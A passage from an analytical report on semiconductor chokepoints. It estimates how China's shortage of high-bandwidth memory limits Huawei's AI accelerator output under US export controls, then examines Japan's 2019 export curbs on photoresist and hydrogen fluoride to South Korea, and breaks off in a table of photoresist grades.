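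Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). A shortage of either logic dies or memory could explain this, but the evidence for memory is stronger. Half the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate probably use slower memory than HBM, which would not relieve a shortage of logic dies. Epoch AI concludes that HBM is what limits Huawei, as do Patel and colleagues.

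Logic dies are probably not Huawei's main limit in late 2026, but they may well be for smaller designers, which cannot count on the same share of SMIC's wafers. Logic could also become the limit for Huawei again as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could stretch its memory by pairing more computing power with each gigabyte, but each accelerator would then need more logic, and SMIC's wafers could again become the limit.

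## High-bandwidth memory as the limit on China's accelerators

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for Huawei's accelerators, but most accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China has only just begun to make the advanced kinds. Until late 2024, Huawei could get HBM from South Korea. The United States then restricted both the memory and the tools for making it, leaving Huawei to rely on its stockpile, smuggling and the first output of Chinese producers.

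### How HBM is made

An HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies, usually 8 or 12, on top of a base die that manages the traffic between the memory and the processor. A stack of HBM3E, the type in most of Nvidia's current accelerators, sends data over 1,024 connections at once. Each carries at least 9.2 gigabits per second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). The whole stack therefore delivers 1,024 × 9.2 / 8, or about 1,180 gigabytes per second. Production goes roughly as follows:

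1. The fab makes DRAM wafers. Each memory cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which sits in a very deep, narrow hole. In advanced DRAM the hole is less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep.
2. An etching tool cuts much larger holes, called through-silicon vias, into the wafer. CXMT's HBM3E has about 3,000 in each layer. A tool that etches 7 micrometres a minute needs about seven minutes for holes 50 micrometres deep.
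3. Deposition tools line the holes with an insulator, a barrier layer and a thin "seed" layer of copper. A plating tool then fills them with copper.
4. The manufacturer glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds down its back, from about 775 micrometres to about 50. Another etching tool removes the last of the silicon covering the copper. It has to stop at exactly the right depth and correct for any unevenness that the grinder left.
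5. The manufacturer tests the dies, saws the wafer apart and discards the faulty ones.
6. A bonding machine stacks the good dies on the base die and joins them with microbumps, which are tiny beads of solder. A resin fills the gaps and helps to carry away heat.
7. The manufacturer tests the finished stack at full speed before a packaging company mounts it beside a logic die.

The next table lists the specialised tools and materials. Most of it comes from Epoch AI's list for a related chip-stacking method that shares these steps. The information on bonding machines comes from Patel and colleagues.

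| Step | Tools and materials | Main suppliers | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Deep silicon etching tools | Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Cover Lam Research but not Tokyo Electron |
| Filling vias | Deposition and plating tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes |
| Supporting the thin wafer | Carriers, adhesives, alignment tools | EV Group (Austria); SUSS MicroTec (Germany); 3M, Brewer Science (US) | None |
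| Thinning | Grinders | Disco, Accretech (Japan) | Limited |
| Stacking | Bonding machines that use heat and pressure | Hanmi (South Korea) | Cover advanced models |

### How losses compound

A manufacturer cannot take a finished stack apart to replace a bad layer, so one failed layer usually wastes all the others. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ:

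| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Taller stacks hold more memory but waste more dies. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 good dies of 3 gigabytes each and a 95% success rate per layer. It would get about 1,990 gigabytes of working memory from 8-layer stacks and about 1,620 gigabytes, 19% less, from 12-layer stacks.

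Faults in the DRAM do not compound in this way if testing catches them before stacking. HardverFokusz.hu gives CXMT's yields as 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later stages. The product is 21%, close to the site's overall figure of 20%. A 70% yield on 8-layer stacks would mean about 95.6% of layers succeed. If these second-hand figures are right, CXMT loses far more memory in making the dies than in stacking them.

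Packaging failures waste memory as well as logic dies. Huawei's 910C has eight memory stacks, so if only 80% of packages survive assembly, each finished accelerator uses up ten stacks on average.

### The US control on HBM

The December 2024 rule on chipmaking tools also restricted HBM for the first time. Exporters need a licence to send memory to China if its "memory bandwidth density" is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This is the bandwidth of the stack divided by the area it covers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every HBM stack then in production was above the limit. The table shows why, using typical rounded figures:

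| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR (phone memory) package | 70 | 170 | 0.4 |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 |
| HBM3E | 1,180 | 110 | 10.7 |

The bureau limited density rather than bandwidth because accelerator designers could have avoided a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks. The density limit also does not cover ordinary memory, including LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones.

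The bureau applied an existing foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to HBM so that its controls would cover the memory Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea. Officials presume denial for Chinese companies, but presume approval when the company receiving the memory in China and its ultimate parent are both headquartered outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to sell HBM to a Chinese company's operations in most other countries.

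The control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Separate US rules restrict such packages, which are AI chips or similar products, according to their computing power. A stack still counts as memory if the only logic attached to it is the base die, so that die does not exempt it from the control.

A licence exception lets American and allied companies keep using packaging plants in China for less advanced HBM, with a density below 3.3. By the figures above, this covers HBM2 but not HBM2E. The exporter must ship the memory directly to the packaging plant, without using distributors. A plant that is not American- or allied-owned must send the finished packages back to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them. If more than 1% are missing, the exporter must either find out why before shipping any more or report the loss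 to the bureau within 60 days.

### Restricting the memory and the tools together

The same rule made it harder for China to produce HBM. Its new definition of advanced DRAM divides the memory in a whole stack by the area the stack covers. An HBM3E die that stores 24 gigabits on 110 square millimetres holds 0.22 gigabits per square millimetre, below the limit of 0.288. A stack of eight holds 1.75, six times the limit. A fab that makes HBM can therefore fall under the restrictions on advanced production even if each die is below the density limit.

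The bureau also required a licence to send two tools for making vias anywhere in China. One etches holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and the other exposes the copper after grinding. The bureau required a licence for tools that etch and line ordinary DRAM capacitors, which fabs also use for less advanced chips, only when they were going to particular buyers or advanced fabs.

The US controls on memory and on tools reinforce each other. If the United States had restricted only the memory, CXMT could have bought the best tools and replaced the imports sooner, and if it had restricted only the tools, Huawei could have kept buying from Samsung. In the formula for lost output given earlier, sQ − I, the ban on HBM raises s, the share of supply that the buyer loses, and the tool controls raise Q, the time the buyer needs to find a replacement. Suppose Huawei loses all its imports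 and has 21 months of stock. It loses three months of production if Chinese HBM is ready after 24 months, and 15 months if a lack of tools delays Chinese HBM by another year.

But the tool controls have had large gaps. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still get leading equipment for making vias from Japan. CXMT had bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the Commerce Department to add it to the Entity List, which the department had still not done. They also think restrictions on Hanmi's newest bonding machines matter little, because older machines can do the same job more slowly at not much higher cost.

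Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make vias and stack the dies, so CXMT does not have to do all the work itself, and a control aimed only at CXMT would miss part of the supply chain.

### The stacks bought before the ban

Patel and colleagues estimate that suppliers provided China with 13 million HBM stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung. The US government announced the control on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply. By the same estimate, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks that month. The company had struggled to sell its HBM to American accelerator designers, and reports of the coming restrictions had given Chinese buyers months to prepare.

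Each 910C uses eight stacks, so if 80% of packages survive, 7 million stacks are enough for 700,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends of all types in 2025, so the month's delay may have given Huawei enough memory for most of a year's production.

The whole stockpile would have lasted about 21 months at the rate of production they forecast for 2025, if Huawei had received all of it. Epoch AI works out what was left at the start of 2026:

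1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. From late 2024 to the end of 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Allowing for the 20% of packages that fail, these used up 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Smuggling added to the supply. Epoch AI estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 saved Huawei enough of its stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. It based the estimate on unusual rises in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming that the excess came from HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, since a distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons. Patel and colleagues believe that this particular trade stopped after they exposed it, though there may be others.

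Chinese companies still buy HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which is based on a Reuters report. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive, which is further evidence that memory is limiting their production.

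### CXMT starts making HBM3E

CXMT began trial production of HBM3E in August 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu. This stage is called risk production because the manufacturer makes wafers before fully proving the process. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making small quantities, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggested that mass production could follow in 2027.

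In late October Reuters' sources said CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, even though only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. It will probably also cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT has sent customers two versions, a standard design and one intended to improve yield.

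A company selling on an open market would struggle to find buyers for memory that is slower and more expensive than its competitors'. CXMT can go ahead with HBM3E production because its customers have few legal alternatives. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, also links the decision to China's memory shortage.

Morgan Stanley said on 5 December that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40%, according to the Korean newspaper article *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026). Two days earlier, Nomura had put the yield after final testing at about 25%. The two banks may have measured yield at different stages, since CXMT's finished stacks could pass testing at a lower rate than its dies do in an early test.

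Low yields are normal when mass production begins. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly achieved 10% to 20% when they started mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, though neither publishes its figures. 장 reports that people in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50% to 70% in the second quarter of 2027. Morgan Stanley's and Nomura's figures cannot yet confirm such fast improvement. CXMT has also postponed the opening of a 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year, which limits how much memory it can finish in the meantime.

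### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei sells two versions of its Ascend 950 with memory under its own brand, but has not disclosed who makes the memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, half the 910C's bandwidth. The 950DT uses the same logic dies but has up to 144 gigabytes and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is similar to LPDDR and may come from CXMT. A purported photograph of the chip shows what look like memory modules, placed too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, because the 950PR was in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but hardly any HBM.

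Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the first stage of answering a user's request, in which an AI model processes the whole prompt at once. Prefill takes a lot of computation for each byte that the chip reads from memory. In the next stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one piece at a time and has to read its parameters again for each piece. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes, reading them once takes 63 milliseconds on a 950PR and 25 on a 950DT. For a single user, the 950PR could produce at most 16 pieces a second, and the 950DT 40. A chip serving many users at once can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, but the reading doesn't get any faster.

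The 950DT has four memory stacks, so each must deliver 1 terabyte per second to reach Huawei's published bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.82 terabytes per second per stack, or 3.3 in total. If CXMT's HBM3E is no faster than that, accelerators that use it will fall short of the published bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT has 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce 8-layer stacks.

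### From stacks to accelerators

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million stacks would make 250,000 accelerators if no packages failed and 200,000 if a fifth of them did. Making 300,000 would take 2.4 million stacks even if none failed. The same 2 million stacks would supply twice as many 950DTs, which use four each.

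The number of wafers needed to make these stacks depends on yield. The formula given earlier yields about 580 dies of 110 square millimetres per wafer, enough for 72 stacks of eight if no dies or stacks fail. The next table shows what 10,000 wafers a month would produce in a year after die and stacking losses, assuming that a fifth of the accelerators then fail in packaging.

| Overall HBM yield | Stacks a year | If all go into 910Cs | If all go into 950DTs |
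|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2 million | 220,000 | 430,000 |
| 40% | 3.5 million | 350,000 | 690,000 |
| 70% | 6.1 million | 610,000 | 1.2 million |

The difference between Nomura's and Morgan Stanley's estimates of CXMT's yield therefore amounts to about 260,000 950DTs a year for every 10,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT's HBM capacity will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. At 30,000 wafers a month, the difference would be almost 800,000 accelerators a year.

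### Epoch AI's forecast

In *Huawei's roadmap to 2031*, Epoch AI forecasts how much computing power Huawei can produce compared with Nvidia. It converts every accelerator into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak computing speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. The forecast for 2026 adds up Huawei's sources of memory:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
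|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR or similar, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese producer | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would then be 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The accelerators with Chinese HBM would amount to about 0.5%.

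These figures partly support Patel and colleagues, who predicted that a shortage of HBM would reduce Huawei's output in 2026 unless it could smuggle in more. By Epoch AI's count, output nearly doubles, but only half of the accelerators have HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei avoided a fall in output by using LPDDR or similar memory in an accelerator designed for the work that such memory suits best.

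For 2027 and 2028, Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile is gone and leaves out smuggling and LPDDR. It starts from the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month, which it expects to reach 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

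The result for 2028 is about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's lead falls from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times, and its causes change:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

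Huawei narrows the gap in memory because CXMT and XMC produce much more of it and waste less. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's new accelerators do far more computing per gigabyte. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors would account for almost as much of the gap as its lack of memory.

How Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's depends on the measure. Peak computing speed matters most for training and prefill, while decoding depends more on memory bandwidth. Measured by total bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Neither measure accounts for differences in software, which Epoch AI thinks would make Huawei's real performance worse.

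### What could overturn the forecast

Higher yields alone would not bring Huawei close to Nvidia. If CXMT's overall yield is 25%, even a 100% yield would only quadruple its output, and Epoch AI's figure for 2028 already includes some improvement. Better yields could still matter greatly within China, because they might allow Huawei to ship more than a million accelerators with Chinese HBM instead of a few hundred thousand.

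CXMT could also devote far more of its wafers to HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to have capacity for about 300,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2025. If half went to HBM at a 25% yield, they would provide about 33 million stacks a year, enough for 6.5 million 950DTs, or 14% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026. CXMT would need many more tools for making vias to convert that much capacity, and Patel and colleagues argue that well-aimed controls could slow the conversion "massively". The forecast of 1% therefore depends partly on how well the United States and Japan restrict those tools.

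Expansion is likely to continue after 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, up to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

Lower-bandwidth memory offers a quicker way around the shortage. Five million 950PRs would supply about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output in 2026. But they would need about 22,000 SMIC wafers a month at the higher of the defect densities considered earlier, so Huawei might run short of logic dies instead. Huawei's published plans do not include more accelerators of this kind, though Epoch AI notes that plans can change in a severe shortage. New AI models that need less bandwidth would make such accelerators more useful but would also help Nvidia.

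Smuggling would have to grow enormously to bring Huawei's output close to Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese producers. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

The United States could end the shortage much faster by lifting its ban on HBM. Patel and colleagues reported that Chinese negotiators asked for looser HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for lithography tools or access to TSMC. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, compared with 300,000 using only Chinese memory. At a 40% yield, the higher output would take about 35,000 SMIC wafers a month, more than half the advanced capacity they forecast for that year.

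## Photoresists and hydrogen fluoride: Japan's curbs on South Korea in 2019, and the case of China

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export rules for three chemicals that South Korean factories use to make chips and displays, which threatened the supplies of Samsung and SK hynix, the two largest makers of HBM. The two companies held more than 60% of the world's memory-chip market, according to Asia Times, so a halt in their production would have hurt computer makers everywhere. One of the three chemicals was photoresist, which is a more likely chokepoint than neon or helium because a few Japanese companies make it to order.

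### The court rulings and Japan's security grounds

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered several Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work under Japanese colonial rule in the 1940s. The Japanese government objected that a 1965 treaty had already settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced the new export rules. The ministry said that export control is "built based on international relations of trust", as BSS's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019) reported.

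METI added that "inappropriate incidents" had occurred but refused to give details. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) collects public reports that might explain the phrase. CISTEC is a Japanese non-governmental organisation that specialises in export controls, and its account defends Tokyo's position. It lists these incidents, among others:

- In 2018 Japan exported about 36,800 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, and South Korea sent about 4,050 tonnes on to China, to provinces where its chipmakers have factories. South Korean officials had approved this trade, but Japan had licensed the chemical for use in South Korea.
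- South Korea recorded 39,650 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride gas going back to Japan as defective, while Japan recorded only 120 kilograms arriving.
- South Korea had detected 156 unauthorised exports of sensitive goods since 2015, a few of them involving hydrogen fluoride.

Hydrogen fluoride is a raw material for the nerve agent sarin, so Japan had grounds to track it more closely. None of the incidents involves the other two chemicals, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. The economist Younghoon Kim doubts that security was the main motive and suggests, in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (2024), that Japan used the threat of a ban to press South Korea over the labour rulings.

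### From bulk to individual licences

From 4 July 2019, Japanese companies could no longer use bulk licences, which cover many shipments, to send the three chemicals to South Korea. They needed individual licences, which require the exporter to report the end user, the product's specifications and other details of each contract. They also had to apply to METI's central licensing division instead of a regional office, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. CISTEC puts the usual wait at 30 to 40 days and the standard period for a decision at 90 days.

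The new rule was narrower than many people assumed. It covered only photoresists for EUV lithography, which chipmakers were just starting to use, and only types of fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic, for certain new uses such as flexible displays. CISTEC estimated that less than 1% of Japan's exports of these two materials needed a licence. The rule covered hydrogen fluoride more broadly, requiring licences for both the gas that fabs use for etching and the liquid they use for cleaning wafers.

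Japan then took South Korea off its "white list" of preferred trading partners. The cabinet decided this on 2 August and it took effect on 28 August, according to EY's *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea* (2019). METI answered South Korean protests in a statement on the day of the change, saying that the move "simply eliminates preferential treatment" that no other Asian country enjoyed. Exporters with strict internal controls could still get bulk licences for most other goods.

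South Korea removed Japan from its own preferred list, complained to the World Trade Organization and refused to renew an agreement on sharing military intelligence. The two countries resumed regular talks on export controls on 16 December 2019, according to a METI list of announcements. Four days later Japan allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. The restrictions on the other two materials lasted until relations improved in 2023. METI announced on 16 March that year that it was easing them, according to Global Trade Alert's *METI announces easing of export controls for three semiconductor materials*, and Kim dates their formal end to June.

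### How much South Korea depended on Japan

According to many news reports at the time, Japan provided more than 90% of South Korea's supply of two of the three materials. Customs figures are more mixed. The next table compares Kim's figures for January 2018 to June 2019 with the 2018 figures in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* by Makioka and Zhang (2024), two economists in Japan.

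| Material | What Japan controlled | Japan's share of imports (Makioka and Zhang) | Japan's share of imports (Kim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Types for EUV | 88% | 94% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Gas and liquid | 32% | 43% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Types for some new uses | 21% | 45% |

The shares differ because the two studies use different customs categories. For photoresist and polyimide, both studies' categories are far broader than the products Japan controlled. The hydrogen fluoride figures include ordinary industrial acid as well as the extremely pure kind that fabs need, so they probably understate how much the chipmakers relied on Japan.

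In 2018, South Korea bought only about $73 million of hydrogen fluoride and $398 million of photoresist from Japan, but chips made up a fifth of its exports.

Less information is available about stocks. Kim cites a report in *Nikkei Asia* that Samsung obtained six to ten months' worth of photoresist from a Belgian supplier in the summer of 2019. A Taiwanese commentary, yam News' *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), claims without giving a source that Samsung, SK hynix and LG used up their stocks within three months. On 10 October 2019, just over three months after the rule took effect, South Korea's trade ministry had no reports of damage to production.

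### What happened to each material

METI issued its first licence on 8 August 2019. By 1 November it had approved three shipments of EUV photoresist, after reviews of 30 to 40 days. No company applied to export fluorinated polyimide until mid-September, and METI took about 15 days to approve it. Hydrogen fluoride took much longer. METI first approved the gas at the end of August, about eight weeks after Samsung had reportedly applied, according to The Japan Times (2019). It had still not approved the liquid form by 1 November. Stella Chemifa, a Japanese maker, later received the first licence for the liquid, according to a South Korean report relayed by Bloomberg (2019).

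Kim's monthly customs data show how differently the three trades developed. Each figure is the value of South Korea's imports from Japan as a percentage of the monthly average before the dispute:

| Material | July 2019 | July–December 2019 | July 2019–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 192% | 99% | 110% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 109% | 85% | 83% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17% | 8% | 12% |

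South Korean companies bought almost two months' worth of Japanese photoresist in July 2019, then bought less for several months while using up the extra stock. Most of that stock was of types that needed no licence, so the companies were probably preparing for Japan to widen its rules. Quantities and values moved in much the same way for all three materials, so prices changed little.

An interruption in EUV photoresist alone could easily go unnoticed in these totals. Makioka and Zhang put its price at $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while all Japanese photoresist entering South Korea in 2018 averaged $150, so an amount too small to affect the tonnage could still be valuable. Samsung turned to Belgium, which is the best sign that it worried about EUV photoresist.

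The Belgian supplier, RMQC, is a joint venture between JSR of Japan and the Belgian research centre imec. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose by 947.5% in the third quarter of 2019, mostly because the average price per kilogram rose. South Korea had been buying Belgian photoresist at about $5.50 a kilogram, and was now apparently buying the more expensive EUV type as well. Applied to the 2018 average, the increase is worth about $9 million a quarter, which would buy only 2.3 tonnes at $4,000 a kilogram.

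Makioka and Zhang consider South Korea's increased photoresist imports from Belgium a successful switch away from Japan. Kim disagrees, because Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. If Japanese photoresist was passing through Belgium, South Korea still depended on Japanese supply. Even if RMQC made the photoresist itself, it was using a Japanese company's technology.

### Who replaced Japan's hydrogen fluoride

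Soulbrain, a South Korean company that already supplied Samsung and SK hynix, was building a plant to make hydrogen fluoride as pure as Japan's when the dispute began, according to Taipei Times (2019). In January 2020 the South Korean government announced that Soulbrain could mass-produce liquid hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chips. By September 2020 Samsung had begun using South Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production. The government also promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to develop 100 materials, parts and machines at home.

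Other countries replaced less of Japan's hydrogen fluoride than the studies' summaries suggest. Both report that South Korea turned to other suppliers, including Taiwan. But if South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride before the dispute are set at 100, Kim's figures imply that Japan supplied about 43, China 53 and Taiwan 4. Over the following 18 months, on the same scale, Japan supplied about 5, China 34 and Taiwan 7. China's share rose only because total imports fell by more than half.

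South Korean chipmakers didn't cut production by nearly that much. Domestic production, stocks, lower prices or an end to the re-exports to China, which had taken about 11% of the Japanese supply, must therefore explain most of the gap. Makioka and Zhang, who use a broader customs category, find that total imports hardly changed relative to other products. The two results conflict, and how much domestic production contributed depends on which is right.

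Four South Korean makers of chip chemicals, including Soulbrain, had 39% higher average sales in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and their investment roughly tripled in 2020. Sales at four Japanese companies' South Korean subsidiaries also rose by 56% over the same period, while the parents' sales in Japan fell by 10% in 2021. Makioka and Zhang treat these figures as suggestive, since chip demand was growing anyway.

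South Korea's monthly imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen from $5.29 million to $680,000 a year after the curbs began, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*. Japan's exporters suffered a lasting loss because customers that had approved a new supplier had little reason to come back.

### Separating the curbs from everything else

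Demand for memory chips fell in the second half of 2019, and the pandemic followed in 2020. A simple before-and-after comparison could blame Japan's curbs for changes that had other causes. Makioka and Zhang deal with this by comparing Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of the same chemicals to other countries, and of related products in the same broad customs categories. Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses monthly data from January 2018 to May 2021 and takes roughly this form:

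ln(exports) = β × (controlled chemical going to South Korea) + country-month effect + product-month effect + country-product effect

The country-month effect removes the influence of anything that changes all trade with one country, such as a lockdown. The product-month effect removes worldwide changes in demand for a chemical, and the country-product effect removes permanent differences, such as South Korea's unusually large demand for photoresist. The economists estimate β, which captures what remains, separately for each quarter.

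For hydrogen fluoride in the third quarter of 2019, β is −3.44, which means that exports were 96.8% lower than they would have been without the curbs (e^(−3.44) ≈ 0.032). The estimates for photoresist and polyimide show no clear effect. To test whether the hydrogen fluoride result could be due to chance, the economists repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time treating some other product or country as the target of the curbs. The actual estimate lies outside the range that contains 90% of these placebo estimates. They also built an artificial comparison series, mainly from South Korea's imports of Chinese hydrogen fluoride and of a similar Japanese chemical, and again found a large fall.

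The study may overstate the fall in exports to South Korea, because Japanese makers may have redirected their hydrogen fluoride to countries in the comparison group. An earlier version, Makioka and Zhang (2023), did find that exports to the United States had nearly doubled, and it put the fall in exports to South Korea at 87.9%. Kim's raw customs figures show a fall of 92% in the second half of 2019, so any overstatement is small.

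Their findings about chip production are much less certain. South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but the economists warn that weak demand for memory could explain the drop. They also estimate that imports of Dutch chipmaking tools fell by 98.6% in the third quarter, perhaps because chipmakers postponed new machines until they were sure of their chemical supply. But delays to a few scanners could cause a fall of that size, and a company with too much unsold memory would have reason to delay them even without the curbs.

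South Korea's exports of chipmaking tools to China rose more than eightfold at the same time, and Makioka and Zhang suspect that South Korean chipmakers were moving production there to secure their supplies. But the data would look the same if the companies were carrying out expansions they had already planned for their Chinese plants.

### Did the curbs fail, or did Japan never cut off supply?

Japan did not cut off South Korea's supply of photoresist or polyimide. Its export controls covered only a small part of the trade, and it approved the applications it received. South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan were higher over the next 18 months than before. Production continued because the chemicals kept arriving, so the episode does not show how long Samsung could have kept producing without them.

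Hydrogen fluoride comes closer to a real test. Shipments of the gas stopped almost completely for about two months, and shipments of the liquid for at least four. Kim writes that Japan never enforced a restriction, which is true in the sense that it announced no ban, but a fab can't use a chemical that is still awaiting an export licence.

The formula for lost output from the chokepoint section, sQ − I, gives a rough estimate of how much stock South Korea needed to avoid losing output. If it lost 43% of its supply for four months, 1.7 months of stock would have been enough. If it depended on Japan for closer to 90% of the purest grades, it would have needed 3.6 months. Production did not visibly fall, so the chipmakers had enough stock, relied less on Japan than people believed, or found substitutes within a few months.

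South Korean companies kept avoiding Japanese hydrogen fluoride even after Japan began granting licences. Kim explains this with a model in which a company facing the risk of a ban can either stockpile the Japanese product or buy elsewhere. Buying elsewhere makes more sense when other suppliers already have a large share, as with hydrogen fluoride. Companies have more reason to stockpile a product like photoresist, which comes almost entirely from Japan.

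The paperwork also acts like a price increase. Kim estimates the increase at 8% for photoresist and 20% for hydrogen fluoride, based on how South Korea's imports had responded to a trade agreement with the United States. He takes the elasticity of substitution between countries from older research, at 2.16 for photoresist and 5.12 for hydrogen fluoride. At these values, purchases from Japan, relative to those from elsewhere, would fall by about 15% for photoresist (1 − 1.08^(−2.16)) and 61% for hydrogen fluoride (1 − 1.20^(−5.12)). The actual fall for hydrogen fluoride was about 84%. The months without licences and the fear of another interruption could account for the difference.

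Japan's curbs did little for several years to change South Korea's position on wartime labour, if that was their aim, and Japan lost part of a market. If the aim was only to track where Japan's hydrogen fluoride went, the licences achieved it, although Japan was soon selling South Korea much less. The episode is fairly good evidence that a rich country with its own chemical industry can replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year. It is weak evidence about replacing photoresist, because Japan kept selling it and the main alternative source was half Japanese.

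### Which photoresists China needs

Photoresist makers sort their products by the light that exposes them. KrF and ArF, two of the grades, are named after krypton fluoride and argon fluoride, the gas mixtures in the lasers of DUV scanners. The table shows the finest chips each grade is typically used for. Estimates of China's self-sufficiency come from yam News and *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

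| Grade | Wavelength | Typical process nodes | Share China makes itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | 90 nm and older | Over 30% (Huxiu); over 60% (yam News) |
| KrF | 248 nm | About 250 to 90 nm | Over 15% in 2025 (Huxiu); under 5% (yam News) |
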